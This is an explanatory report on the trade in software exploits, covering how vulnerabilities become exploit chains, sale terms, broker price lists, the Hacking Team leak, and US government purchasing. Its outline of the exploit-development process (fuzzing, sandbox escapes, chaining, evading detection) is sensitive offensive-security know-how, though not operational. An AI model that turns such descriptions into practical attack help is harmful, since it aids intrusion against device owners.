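# The market for software exploits: government buyers, brokers and the legality of selling vulnerabilities to foreign states

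## What an exploit is and how one is sold

An exploit is working code, or a technique, that uses a flaw in software or hardware, called a vulnerability, to gain access to a device or control over it. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and police forces buy exploits to read a suspect's messages, watch another government's network or prepare sabotage. The small trade that supplies them consists of researchers who find the flaws, brokers who buy from researchers or match them with buyers, defence contractors, and spyware companies, which sell governments complete systems for hacking devices. Whether a sale is lawful depends on where the seller lives, who the buyer is and what the seller knows of the buyer's plans.

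The most valuable exploits use a vulnerability that the software maker does not know about. Engineers call such a vulnerability a zero-day, because the company has had zero days to fix it, and they use the same word for an exploit built on it. Once the software maker or the public learns of the flaw, it becomes an n-day. It can stay useful long after that, since a fix protects only the devices on which someone has installed it. The most famous zero-days are the four in Microsoft products that the Stuxnet worm used to attack Iran's nuclear programme. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites Stuxnet as the exception, since most uses of zero-days stay hidden.

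### From a flaw to a hacking system

In 2015, Android had a group of flaws in the code that reads media files, which became known as Stagefright. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes how an attacker could hijack a phone by sending it a crafted media message. This kind of attack is called zero-click because the phone's owner does not have to touch anything.

Someone has to find the flaw first. Researchers read the code by hand, or they run a fuzzer, a program that throws junk data at the software until it crashes. A crash is only a lead. The researcher traces it back to the faulty piece of code and then looks for a way to cause it every time. That yields a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw is real, and this is usually all that a bug bounty asks for. (A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a vulnerability so that the software maker can fix it.)

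Many crashes are of no use to an attacker. The researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed estimated the useful share at anywhere from under 1% to, in one case, as much as half. When a flaw is useful, the next step is to control the software rather than crash it, so that a malformed file makes the phone run the attacker's instructions. The exploit then has to work on different models and software versions, on a busy phone as well as an idle one in a laboratory, and preferably without a crash that would reveal it. Some teams test every configuration about a thousand times. The customer also gets documentation listing side effects, such as log entries, that the operator will need to clean up.

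A reliable exploit for the media code may still give the attacker access to only a small part of the phone. Modern operating systems run apps in a sandbox, a compartment with few rights, so a second exploit has to break out of it, and a third may have to take over the core of the operating system. Exploits that work in sequence like this form an exploit chain. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, an Atlantic Council study based on about thirty interviews, found that attackers now often need a chain to achieve any effect at all on a modern, well-defended system. This creates a market for individual links in a chain. A firm that has two links may go to a broker for the missing one, though not every exploit fits every chain.

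Even a full chain only gets the attacker into the phone. A separate program, the implant, stays there and collects data, and the operator needs servers to send it commands and receive the data. Governments with skilled hackers can buy the chain and supply the rest themselves. Less sophisticated clients can buy everything together from a spyware company, which guarantees to keep it running for an agreed period. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is the best-known product of this kind.

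Finding a flaw and turning it into a working exploit takes much longer than it used to. In the records that Ablon and Bogart studied, which run from 2002 to 2016, the median time from finding an exploitable flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days, and their interviewees said the search beforehand took about a month. Assuming a salary of $150,000 plus 40% in overheads, they calculated a labour cost of about $30,000 per exploit, leaving out failed searches. The people DeSombre Bernsen interviewed in 2024 and 2025 said an exploit against a widely used product took 6 to 18 months of full-time work, which would cost between $105,000 and $315,000 at the same salary and overheads. The later estimate covers more of the work, from the search to testing, on targets that have grown harder, but the tenfold difference at the upper end is too large to be explained by what each estimate includes. Because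 each exploit takes so long, a small firm may depend on one or two sales a year.

### Three outlets

A researcher who finds a valuable software flaw can report it for a bounty, sell it to a government (directly or through a broker), or sell it to criminals.

Bounty programmes pay researchers the least but also require the least of them. The researcher submits a description of the flaw and a proof of concept, keeps quiet while the software maker prepares a fix, commonly for up to ninety days, and can then often take public credit. Government and criminal buyers pay roughly ten times as much, according to an earlier RAND estimate that Ablon and Bogart repeat. Much of that gap exists because bounty programmes want information about a flaw, while the other buyers want a finished exploit that works every time. The ratio therefore overstates how much extra a researcher earns just for keeping the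 flaw secret.

When a government buys an exploit, the secrecy has no fixed end, and the software maker may learn of the flaw years later or never. The seller usually promises not to offer the exploit to anyone else and may have to keep it working. Criminal buyers also want secrecy, and generally nobody tells the software maker about the flaw. Neither party to a criminal sale can sue if the other breaks a promise.

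The researcher who finds a flaw may receive much less than the final buyer pays. A former official of the White House's cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that someone who doesn't know the going rates might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that the final government customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. Brokers' advertised prices, which run into the millions for the phones that are hardest to hack, are therefore a poor guide to what researchers earn.

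The outlets also draw on different groups of people. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for others, had about 600,000 registered users in 2020. Ablon and Bogart give estimates of 300 to 3,000 for the number of people worldwide who can build a first-rate exploit.

### Why governments buy, and why they often use old flaws

That scarcity is the main reason governments buy. Researchers tend to master one platform or one class of flaw, so an agency that wants to develop its own exploits needs a specialist for every phone, browser and router its targets might use. According to DeSombre Bernsen, agencies in both the United States and China have turned to private suppliers as their internal supply shrank and their demand grew. Small research firms offer high pay, flexible hours and a culture that hackers prefer to that of a government office. Even the richest agencies buy from outside suppliers.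 The CIA had purchased four of the fourteen exploits for Apple's iPhone software covered in agency files that WikiLeaks published in 2017, as Max Smeets notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*.

Smeets writes that mature cyber commands and intelligence agencies still rely mainly on known flaws. They do so partly to conserve their zero-days, since each use of one risks exposing it. Many targets are also months or years behind on their updates, so an inexpensive n-day will work against them. A zero-day is worth its price against a target who installs every fix. The US National Security Agency built a tool, FOXACID, that matched exploits to targets automatically. It saved the most valuable exploits for the most important people and used less valuable ones against technically skilled targets who were likely to notice.

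### The steps of a sale

Exploits are awkward to sell because the buyer is paying mostly for knowledge of the flaw. A buyer who studies the code before paying can rebuild it without buying it. Paying first is risky because the exploit may fail outside the laboratory, target a flaw the software maker has already fixed, or already belong to several other governments. Economists call the general problem Arrow's information paradox.

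The seller first has to find a buyer, which is hard because agencies do not advertise and a firm normally needs an existing government contract to sell through or a personal contact inside. Researchers without either go to brokers. In 2017 that business seemed nearly over. One former broker told Ablon and Bogart, "There is no money or future in being a broker," and their other informants preferred to deal with customers directly. But eight years later DeSombre Bernsen found exploits passing through several layers of middlemen, each adding a mark-up. The need to chain exploits together may partly explain these layers, since it gives firms a reason to buy parts from one another.

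The seller first describes the exploit without revealing the flaw it uses. The description covers the product and versions affected, the access the exploit gives, how often it works, and whether the victim has to click on anything. An interested buyer then gets a period to test the exploit on its own devices and can reject it if it does not perform as described. Some sellers lend reusable code for these tests and take it back afterwards. The buyer pays part of the price on acceptance and the rest in instalments over the following months, which stop if the software maker fixes the flaw. The seller therefore bears some of the risk of a fix and has less reason to sell the same exploit again, because a second customer makes discovery more likely. The leaked emails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, record deals on terms like these.

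Exclusivity costs extra, and most government buyers insist on it. Some sellers grant it only for a time by leasing the exploit, typically for about two years, under a licence that sets out what the customer may do with it. Nobody can enforce that licence once an agency has the code. Buyers cannot enforce exclusivity either. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that a broker had resold the team's exploits to several parties. If the same exploit turns up elsewhere, the seller can blame a collision, in which two or more parties independently discover the same vulnerability, and the buyer cannot tell whether it was a collision or a resale. Smeets points out that an agency that suspects others hold its exploit has an incentive to use it quickly, before someone else's carelessness exposes it, rather than save it for a more important target.

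The last part of the deal is maintenance. A routine update can break an exploit even if nobody has noticed the flaw, because programmers have rewritten that part of the product. This had happened to 21 of the 207 exploits in the RAND records. Buyers therefore pay for repairs and replacements, or subscribe for a flat yearly fee that covers everything a company finds. A subscription also steadies the seller's income, since exploits can stop working before they are sold. One team told Ablon and Bogart that 99% of its exploits reached a customer, while another put the figure closer to half.

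### How long an exploit lasts

The value of all these terms depends on how long the flaw stays secret, and two studies from 2017 tried to measure that.

Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the exploits held by a private research group. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used its products. They searched public databases, mailing lists and blogs for signs that outsiders had found the same flaws. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter were dead within about a year and a half, half within 5.07 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. No characteristic of an exploit, such as the platform it attacked or the type of flaw it used, reliably predicted how long it would last. They also estimated that outsiders would find and disclose a median of about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, if its owner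 removed the dead exploits at the end of each year.

In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, a company that sells information on undisclosed flaws, disputed the long lifetimes and put the average nearer one year. One detail in the RAND data supports him. The group had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and the seven that outsiders later exposed had lasted less than a year and a half on average. The sample is tiny, but Ablon and Bogart thought it might be a reason to build exploits in-house when a long life matters.

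Herr and colleagues studied the question using public data. They collected 2,679 serious vulnerabilities from the records of four software projects and found that at least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures reflect an October 2017 correction, which removed some duplicates that Google's own fuzzers had generated automatically. The original July version had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US National Security Agency might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year, but the revision dropped that calculation.

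The gap between 5.7% and 12.7% comes largely from what each study counted. The RAND exploits were ones that skilled people had chosen for use in operations, and many lay deeper in the code than a fuzzer reaches. "I have never cursed a bug bounty for foiling my plans," one researcher told RAND. *Taking Stock* counted whatever flaws people had reported, including easy ones, and a report from the software maker's own staff could count as the second discovery. The studies also used different time windows. *Taking Stock* could record a duplicate only between the first report and the public fix, often a matter of weeks, because nobody has a reason to report a flaw again after that. This lowers its figure. Neither study could detect the event a government buyer fears most, which is a rival service finding the flaw and keeping it secret.

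Small differences in the yearly rediscovery rate matter a great deal over the life of a contract. If a share *q* of exploits is lost to rediscovery each year, and the rate stays constant, an exploit's chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At 5.7% a year, the chance of lasting three years is 0.943³, or about 84%. At 20%, close to the Android figure, it is 0.8³, or about 51%. A chain of exploits is less likely to last, because losing one link can break the whole chain. With three links that fail independently, the chance that all of them survive three years is about 59% at the lower rate and 13% at the higher, which helps explain why buyers pay for maintenance.

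The 84% is probably too high, even on RAND's own evidence. In Ablon and Bogart's model, an average life of 6.9 years means that about 13.5% of exploits die each year and about 65% survive for three years. Their 5.7% is lower partly because it is the median of yearly rates that varied widely, and partly because the calculation included exploits of uncertain status and exploits disabled by a rewrite of the code, which the survival estimate left out. On this reading, the two studies' results are closer than their headline numbers suggest. The 20% figure also has weaknesses. It applies a rate observed among reported flaws over short periods to a flaw kept secret for years. It also assumes that the rate is constant, but in the Chrome and Android data more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

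Steady bug-hunting may also shorten the life of secret exploits. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) studied the Chromium and Firefox bounty programmes, using rediscovery to measure how hard flaws are to find. It concluded that finding and fixing flaws makes the attacker's search harder.

The data in both 2017 studies also come from a time when people did the searching, using fuzzers. RAND's records end in March 2016 and those of Herr and colleagues in 2017. By 2025, researchers DeSombre Bernsen interviewed were describing collisions as increasingly common, because a few large companies make most of the products worth attacking and everyone is looking at the same code. AI systems that can search that code at scale are likely to shorten lifetimes further.

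## Exploit brokers: the Hacking Team emails and the published price lists

The most detailed evidence of how exploits are bought and sold comes from the leaked emails of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan that bought many of its exploits from outsiders. An intruder published more than a million of the company's emails in July 2015. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) used them to reconstruct the company's dealings with more than a dozen suppliers and would-be suppliers.

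The emails are frank, but Hacking Team was a buyer in the lower half of the market. Many established exploit firms sold only to governments and would not deal with it. Some of the others offered it overpriced or outdated exploits, so most of its suppliers were small and little known.

### What Hacking Team bought

Hacking Team's steadiest supplier was Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who had reported dozens of flaws through bounty programmes. Between October 2013 and April 2015 he sold the company three exploits for Flash, the Adobe plug-in that browsers then used for video and games, at $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. Hacking Team had three days to test the first one. It offered to fly Toropov to Milan to watch, but he let the company test it without him. Hacking Team agreed to pay for that exploit in monthly instalments of $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000, which would stop if Adobe fixed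 the flaw.

For the third exploit, Toropov asked for the whole price up front and promised a replacement if a fix arrived within two months. Hacking Team preferred to hold some money back, so it kept paying in instalments. A fix arrived within a month, and Toropov supplied a fourth exploit for free.

The first of the four lasted about eighteen months. Hacking Team had worried that it resembled the second so closely that Adobe would fix both flaws at once. Toropov replied that in his experience Adobe never found similar bugs. He was right. Adobe fixed the first flaw in April 2015 and learned of the second only from the leak, which also revealed it to everyone else. Kymberlee Price of Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, said attackers were now widely using exploits whose use had previously been limited, according to eWEEK's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research*.

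Toropov sold these exploits without exclusive rights. Exclusivity cost about three times as much, so he needed three non-exclusive sales to earn the same amount. Tsyrklevich infers from this steep discount that Toropov probably resold his exploits often. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International (VBI), a broker, priced a Firefox exploit at $105,000 for exclusive use and $84,000 otherwise, so two non-exclusive sales would have brought in $168,000. By the same reasoning, VBI must have had little hope of a second buyer, or it would have charged more for exclusivity.

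Hacking Team also bought from Netragard, an American security consultancy that also brokered exploits. In 2014 Hacking Team paid $80,500 for a Netragard exploit for Adobe Reader that was priced at $100,000. During testing the exploit failed on the 64-bit version of Windows 8.1. Netragard pointed out that the specification had never included Windows 8.1. The developer offered to add support for it for another $30,000, and Hacking Team seems to have declined. Adobe fixed the flaw the following May.

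Many negotiations ended without a sale. In late 2013 Hacking Team bargained VBI down from $150,000 to $95,000 for exclusive use of a Windows exploit, with two weeks of testing, half the money up front and the rest in four monthly payments. The correspondence stopped before the tests began, and VBI went on advertising the exploit, so the sale probably never happened. A year later Hacking Team wanted VBI's Firefox exploit to attack Tor Browser, an anonymity tool built on Firefox, but took so long to decide that someone else bought the exploit.

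Other offers were poor. The founder of COSEINC, a firm in Singapore, refused to discuss business by phone or inside the country. When Hacking Team finally received his list, two of the three exploits relied on flaws that already had fixes, and the third cost about $360,000. Hacking Team also appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from a firm with questionable credentials.

Hacking Team was dissatisfied for longer with Vupen, a French company that developed and sold exploits. It complained that Vupen won hacking contests with excellent exploits but sent Hacking Team ones that worked only on old or unusual configurations. Vupen answered that a good exploit cost about $100,000 and wasn't worth selling to Hacking Team's customers for $50,000. Another drawback of sharing a supplier was misattribution. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky believed they were tracking Hacking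 Team's code, but it was a component that Vupen supplied with some of its exploits, and several of Vupen's customers were using it.

Hacking Team suspected that firms like Vupen bought most of their exploits from researchers and passed on the higher cost, so it tried to hire researchers itself. At a conference in Singapore in 2014 its staff met Eugene Ching, who set up a company and agreed to work for about $60,000 a year, less than VBI wanted for one Windows exploit designed to break out of browser sandboxes. About eight months later he delivered an exploit of this kind for Chrome and Internet Explorer and received a bonus of about $20,000.

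Hacking Team had less success hiring cheaper help. It paid Rosario Valotta, an Italian fuzzing specialist, €3,500 a month to look for browser crashes. One Firefox crash looked promising, but after months of analysis the company still couldn't turn it into an exploit. Vupen used the same flaw to win the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2014.

### Netragard's programme and Hacking Team's licence

The leak embarrassed Netragard because the firm had promised in a 2010 blog post, *Exploit Acquisition Program*, to sell only to American clients with a justifiable need and never to export an exploit. It checked researchers' identity documents, required exclusivity and paid in three monthly instalments, with prices starting at around $15,000. Hacking Team got round the nationality rule by buying through an American company, CICOM USA, and Netragard knew and agreed. In March 2015 Netragard's founder, Adriel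 Desautels, offered to deal with Hacking Team directly, writing, "We do understand who your customers are both afar and in the US."

After the leak, Netragard said it had sold Hacking Team only one exploit, as an exception to its normal policy. It cut off Hacking Team and promised stricter vetting, Threatpost reported, and later that month it closed the programme. Its closing statement, *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down*, said Hacking Team's sales to human rights violators were "unbeknownst to us until after their breach". That is hard to reconcile with Desautels's email. It also ignores a report published in 2012 by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that Hacking Team's software was being used against activists in the United Arab Emirates. The report came out about a year before Netragard began working with the company.

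Netragard had closed its programme once before because buyers were taking too long to complete deals and pay, according to Dark Reading's *Big Bucks Bug-Brokering Program Shuttered*. The second closure may not have been final either. Tsyrklevich writes that Netragard later restarted the programme, but gives no date. In 2016 Desautels told a conference that nothing could control what buyers did with zero-days, and Pindrop's report on the talk described Netragard as out of the trade.

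In 2014 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the Italian government about Hacking Team's sales to authoritarian states, and the ministry responsible began requiring a separate licence for every export. Hacking Team lobbied senior officials, warning that the requirement could destroy the company. In January 2015 new controls on such software took effect across the European Union. These gave Hacking Team more freedom, because on 3 April the ministry granted it a single authorisation covering 46 countries, including Egypt, Ethiopia and Azerbaijan, as listed in Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked*. The company kept this authorisation for several months after the leak.

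The ministry withdrew that authorisation about a year later. The Italian newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano gave the official reason as "the changing political situation" in some of the countries, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016). Others suspected a link to Giulio Regeni, an Italian student whose torture and killing in Egypt had strained relations between the two governments, but Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* treats this as speculation. Hacking Team could still apply to export to individual countries, as it had before, and its spokesman expected approvals. Sales inside the EU needed no licence. The company still exists under the name Memento Labs.

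### From private prices to public lists

Brokers used to keep their prices private. In March 2012, Forbes published *Shopping For Zero-Days* (Greenberg, 2012), which included a rough price list compiled from sources in the trade. Its main example was an iPhone exploit that a Bangkok broker known as "the Grugq" had sold to an American government contractor for $250,000. The Grugq thought he had asked too little, because the client was "too happy". He made 80% of his revenue in the United States and said that buyers in Russia, China and the Middle East paid less.

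Outsiders had no way to check the list. The security writer Bruce Schneier said in *Buying Exploits on the Grey Market* (Schneier on Security, 2012) that he didn't trust the story, but he cited both the list and the $250,000 sale in a later essay, *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* (Schneier on Security). In the Hacking Team emails, Desautels put an exclusive iPhone exploit at over a million dollars, which lent some support to the idea that such exploits were expensive.

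Unlike the Grugq, Vupen charged customers about $100,000 a year to look through its catalogue, then charged them again for each exploit. *Meet The Hackers Who Sell Spies The Tools To Crack Your PC*, Greenberg's second Forbes article that month (Greenberg, 2012), reports that Vupen sold the same exploit to more than one customer. Its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, had just refused to enter a contest in which Google paid $60,000 for attacks on Chrome and required the winners to explain them. He said he wouldn't share Vupen's technique with Google for a million dollars. He also said that Vupen sold only to NATO governments and their partners, but since about 2009 it had been supplying Hacking Team, a private company with customers well outside NATO.

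Vupen closed in 2015, and in July of that year its founders launched Zerodium in the United States. Zerodium was the first broker to publish a full price list. It advertised $1 million for an iPhone hack in 2015 but had halved the offer to $500,000 by August 2016, when Fortune (2016) found Exodus Intelligence offering the same amount. A month later Zerodium raised its offer to $1.5 million. In 2019 it offered $2.5 million for an Android hack, the first time it had offered more for Android than for the iPhone. In January 2025 it took down its price list and the rest of its website, leaving only an encryption key, and it is now defunct.

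Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that opened in 2017, offered up to $3 million for a complete phone exploit in 2019 and up to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The $9 million was for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message. SC Media listed the 2024 price ranges for individual products. In 2026, Crowdfense was still advertising up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android ones, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* found that Crowdfense pays far less for exploits against equipment at the edge of a company's network.

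The exploit broker Maor Shwartz (2019) gave going rates based on about four years in the business in *Selling 0-days to governments and offensive security companies*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. His figures date from between the Hacking Team leak and Crowdfense's 2024 list, so readers can use them to compare the prices of some similar products over time.

| Exploit | Hacking Team emails, 2013–15 | Shwartz's rates, 2019 | Crowdfense's offers, 2024 |
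|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, running the attacker's code | $105,000 asked | $200,000–400,000 | |
| Windows, gaining higher privileges | $95,000 after bargaining | $250,000–500,000 | |
| Chrome | | $300,000–400,000 without a sandbox escape | up to $3 million |
| iMessage or WhatsApp | | about $1.5 million, zero-click | $3–5 million |
| iPhone | over $1 million, exclusive | $400,000–600,000 for one link in a chain | $5–7 million |

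The Firefox and Windows rows compare fairly similar goods, whose prices rose roughly two to five times in about five years. The lower rows are less reliable because Shwartz's Chrome and iPhone figures are for single parts, while Crowdfense's highest prices are for complete chains. The columns also record different kinds of prices: those sellers asked or a buyer negotiated, one broker's estimates, and another broker's advertised prices.

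### Why an advertised maximum is not a sale price

Shwartz warned researchers that an exploit's going rate doesn't guarantee a buyer. Demand changes, and a capability loses its value when several people are selling it at once. His rates were for a polished product that works about 95% of the time, takes around three seconds and runs on a wide range of devices. Exploits below that standard sell for less or not at all.

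Payments may also stop before the seller has received the full price. Under the terms that VBI offered Hacking Team, a fix after the first monthly instalment would have left the seller with 62.5% of the agreed price, or about $59,000 of $95,000. Shwartz advised researchers to consider a lower offer rather than risk the exploit becoming worthless before it sold.

A broker's budget also limits how often it can pay its top prices. Crowdfense announced $30 million for its entire 2024 programme, enough for three exploits at its top price of $9 million. Zerodium reportedly spent between $400,000 and $600,000 a month in 2015, less than its own million-dollar offer. A broker can attract researchers by advertising a high price even if it almost never pays it, and those researchers may have cheaper exploits to sell.

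Public lists can also understate what brokers pay. SecurityWeek reported that when the Russian broker Operation Zero, which the United States sanctioned in 2026, advertised up to $20 million, its chief executive said Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their lists showed and hadn't updated them. He had an interest in making his own offers look normal, but old lists are a problem for anyone tracking prices.

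This evidence does not support the precise averages in some recent market reports. Meridian Security, an anonymous website, published average prices for early 2026 and percentage changes since 2024 without identifying the sales it used. Buyers and sellers rarely disclose their sales, so an average that doesn't identify its sales is no better than a guess.

### What brokers earn

The Grugq took 15% of the sale price from the seller, so the developer of the $250,000 iPhone exploit received $212,500. Shwartz's firm, Q-recon, charged the buyer instead, adding 17% for companies and 15% for governments. A government would have paid Q-recon $287,500 for an exploit priced at $250,000, and the researcher would have received the full $250,000.

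Shwartz said a broker keeps the researcher's name from the client, handles the contract and knows who is buying. A researcher working alone can usually reach only about five clients and may accept too low a price. The terms he described in 2019 were close to those in the Hacking Team emails. Buyers typically had 14 days to test an exploit and could ask for another seven. They never paid in advance. After testing, they usually paid in full if the price was under $100,000 and paid larger sums in installments.

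Brokers who buy an exploit outright and resell it charge no commission, and the researcher may never learn what the final customer paid.

The most recent evidence on mark-ups comes from Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold's (2026) Atlantic Council study of intermediaries, in *Mythical Beasts*. In late 2025 they held group discussions and private interviews with heads of exploit firms, security researchers and people who had arranged sales to governments in Europe and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Participants said that each broker in a chain adds 10–15% to the price. Roberts and colleagues call this figure anecdotal, and it comes from anonymous participants at one meeting, but it is close to what the Grugq and Shwartz charged.

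Mark-ups of that size cannot explain the biggest gaps between what researchers receive and what governments pay. Three resales at 15% would raise the price of a $100,000 exploit to about $152,000. It would take fifteen to reach $750,000, which a former White House official gave DeSombre Bernsen as a possible final price. The large profits more likely go to buyers who purchase outright from a researcher who doesn't know the market and then resell at the full price. Sellers of complete spyware systems can also add much more than 15%. The reseller MATIC added nearly $1.5 million when it sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau, according to Roberts and colleagues.

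### What the middlemen do, and what they hide

Roberts and colleagues distinguish brokers from resellers, who repackage a finished hacking system and often add training and technical support so that a customer's staff can run it.

Brokers and resellers make possible sales that could not happen directly. Bangladesh bans trade with Israel, but in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, through two companies. Intellexa's reseller Passitora sold the product to the broker, Toru Group, a Swiss company operating out of the British Virgin Islands. The Hacking Team emails record a similar attempt in 2013. The founder of Ability, an Israeli interception firm, could not resell NSO Group's spyware to one customer because of NSO's political commitments, so he asked Hacking Team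 about selling its system to that customer instead.

Each extra company involved in a sale makes the exploit harder to trace. The original seller may not know which government ends up with it, and that government may not know who found it or how many others have it. In Mexico, middlemen wrote contracts vague enough to hide both the product and its maker, NSO. The head of Memento Labs recently said that a client had misused outdated versions of its malware, which Roberts and colleagues take as a sign that a company can lose control of its products once resellers are involved.

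Secrecy also makes it easier to sell the same exploit twice. Participants in the study by Roberts and colleagues said that buyers want a small set of exploits, mainly for iPhones and Android, which tempts brokers to sell one exploit to several spyware companies. In 2019, Shwartz had warned researchers never to turn an exclusive sale into a non-exclusive one, because serious buyers know one another and would find out. The study's participants were apparently less confident that the risk of discovery would deter sellers.

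Even specialists struggle to keep track of who is in the business. The study cites Zerodium as an open marketplace that lists its prices, but Zerodium had taken the list down more than a year earlier. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, puts the wider spyware market at more than 500 entities in over 40 countries.

### Who checks the brokers?

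Shwartz and the people whom Roberts and colleagues interviewed say that trust depends on reputation, and that buyers and sellers ask people they already know. IRIS C2, a Virginia firm that began advertising publicly for exploits, shows that someone without that reputation faces few barriers.

IRIS C2 offered between $10,000 and $7 million for zero-days and parts of exploit chains, and its X account had more than 4,000 followers when Krebs on Security (2026) investigated it in July. The company behind it, Calvexa Group, gave an address occupied by Jack Burkman, a Washington lobbyist. Burkman referred questions to his associate Jacob Wohl, who spoke for the firm and said that Burkman had no part in its daily work. The two men had previously set up fake intelligence companies to spread false claims about public figures. In 2022 both pleaded guilty in Ohio to a felony charge of telecommunications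 fraud over robocalls designed to discourage Black voters.

Wohl told Krebs on Security that IRIS C2 had about 40 employees, none of whom could list the job on LinkedIn. He had no formal training in computer security but said that the firm regularly received unfinished exploits from researchers and made them reliable. He mentioned federal contracts but declined to give details. Calvexa was registered as a federal contractor, but a contracting database showed no direct government contracts. Subcontracts might not appear there, so IRIS C2 may still have had government business. Krebs on Security didn't identify any exploit that IRIS C2 had bought or sold.

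If no agency bought from IRIS C2, the agencies' own caution may have protected them. But nothing stopped the firm from registering as a contractor, advertising payments of millions of dollars or approaching researchers at a security conference. Those researchers had the most to lose, because a seller normally has to hand over a working exploit for testing before being paid.

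## The United States government as a buyer

IRIS C2 and its better-established rivals hope to supply American agencies that use exploits for different purposes. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and wants its access to go unnoticed for as long as possible. The CIA also spies abroad, but its agents can sometimes get physical access to a device. Cyber Command, the armed forces' hacking organisation, prepares to disrupt enemy networks. The FBI usually wants evidence from one suspect's phone or computer, and defence lawyers may later ask how the FBI got in.

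What an agency buys also depends on its staff. According to DeSombre Bernsen, some agencies can use a single exploit, while others need a finished product with built-in safeguards. An agency may also hire a contractor's researchers to work with its own team on a difficult target. In 2023, Executive Order 14093 required agencies that buy complete spyware systems to check for security risks and misuse by foreign governments.

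### How a $100,000 exploit comes to cost $1 million

A former official, describing the market in general rather than a particular sale, said that an uninformed researcher might accept $100,000 for an exploit that the final customer might buy for $750,000 to $1 million. DeSombre Bernsen's other interviews help to explain the gap.

Suppose a freelance researcher in South America has an exploit for a popular phone. Many exploit contracts are classified, so a company that wants one needs a facility clearance, which is government approval to handle secrets, and employees with personal clearances, which foreigners generally cannot hold. A company that contracts directly with the government must also pass an audit of its financial systems and meet federal cybersecurity rules. The freelancer cannot meet these requirements, so they sell the exploit to a broker for $100,000. The broker sells it to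 a small American research firm, which may combine it with others into a chain. If that firm has no suitable contract either, it works as a subcontractor to a large defence company such as L3Harris or RTX (formerly Raytheon), which delivers the exploit to the agency.

The freelancer has received 10% to 13% of the final price. Some of the remaining $650,000 to $900,000 pays for testing, maintenance and holding clearances, but the interviews do not show how much is profit.

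Some agencies also informally restrict the nationality of people working on a contract. Interviewees said that foreigners and small firms often supply these contracts anyway, through intermediaries. The restrictions then raise the price of the exploit and leave the agency knowing less about who wrote it, which is nearly the opposite of their purpose. A senior defence official called the system "horrendously inefficient and broken". DeSombre Bernsen proposes that a government-sponsored broker buy directly from small sellers.

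### What sellers say about their customers

DeSombre Bernsen worked on the study from June 2024 to March 2025. She reviewed the published literature, collected data on hacking competitions and then interviewed about thirty people. They included heads and senior staff of exploit firms in the Five Eyes countries, American defence procurement officials, researchers who follow China, and current and former intelligence and policy officials.

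Very little about American exploit contracts is public, so DeSombre Bernsen relies mainly on interviews. Many interviewees were anonymous, and she discloses that many were current or former colleagues and that one was her husband, who ran a programme on exploit chains at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She usually cites two or more people for a claim, but the trade is so small that they may have heard the same stories. The sellers she interviewed also stand to gain from simpler procurement. She looked mainly at intelligence and military buyers, so her findings may not apply to the FBI.

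An exploit that fails can leave suspicious traces on the target's device, so some agencies make sellers submit their exploits to outside testers, who measure how often they fail. Sellers complain that the testers may work for a competitor and could copy the technique, and that testing gives the software maker more time to find and fix the flaw before the sale.

Some agencies won't tell sellers which products they want to attack, in case the target finds out, so a firm can spend a year developing an exploit that its customer never intended to buy. Other agencies have bought a firm's entire catalogue to hide which exploit they wanted, though DeSombre Bernsen thinks rising prices are making this less common.

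Several sellers said that one agency would not let them offer exploits it had bought to other parts of the government, and some avoided selling even unrelated products to a second agency for fear of upsetting the first. Joint purchases are rare because moving money between agencies takes longer than an exploit usually stays on the market. Two agencies could therefore pay separately for exploits that use the same flaw.

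### The San Bernardino iPhone

The FBI's best-known exploit purchase began with a failure to share information within the bureau. In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C, but could not try every passcode because the software slowed repeated guesses and could erase the data after ten wrong ones. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software to remove these protections. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would put every iPhone owner at risk.

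On 21 March, the day before a hearing in the case, the Justice Department told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI another way into the phone. A week later the department dropped its demand. Its inspector general found in 2018 that the head of one FBI technical unit had begun asking suppliers about the phone only shortly before the bureau went to court. He had believed that his unit's classified tools could not be used in criminal cases. One supplier was about 90% of the way to a solution.

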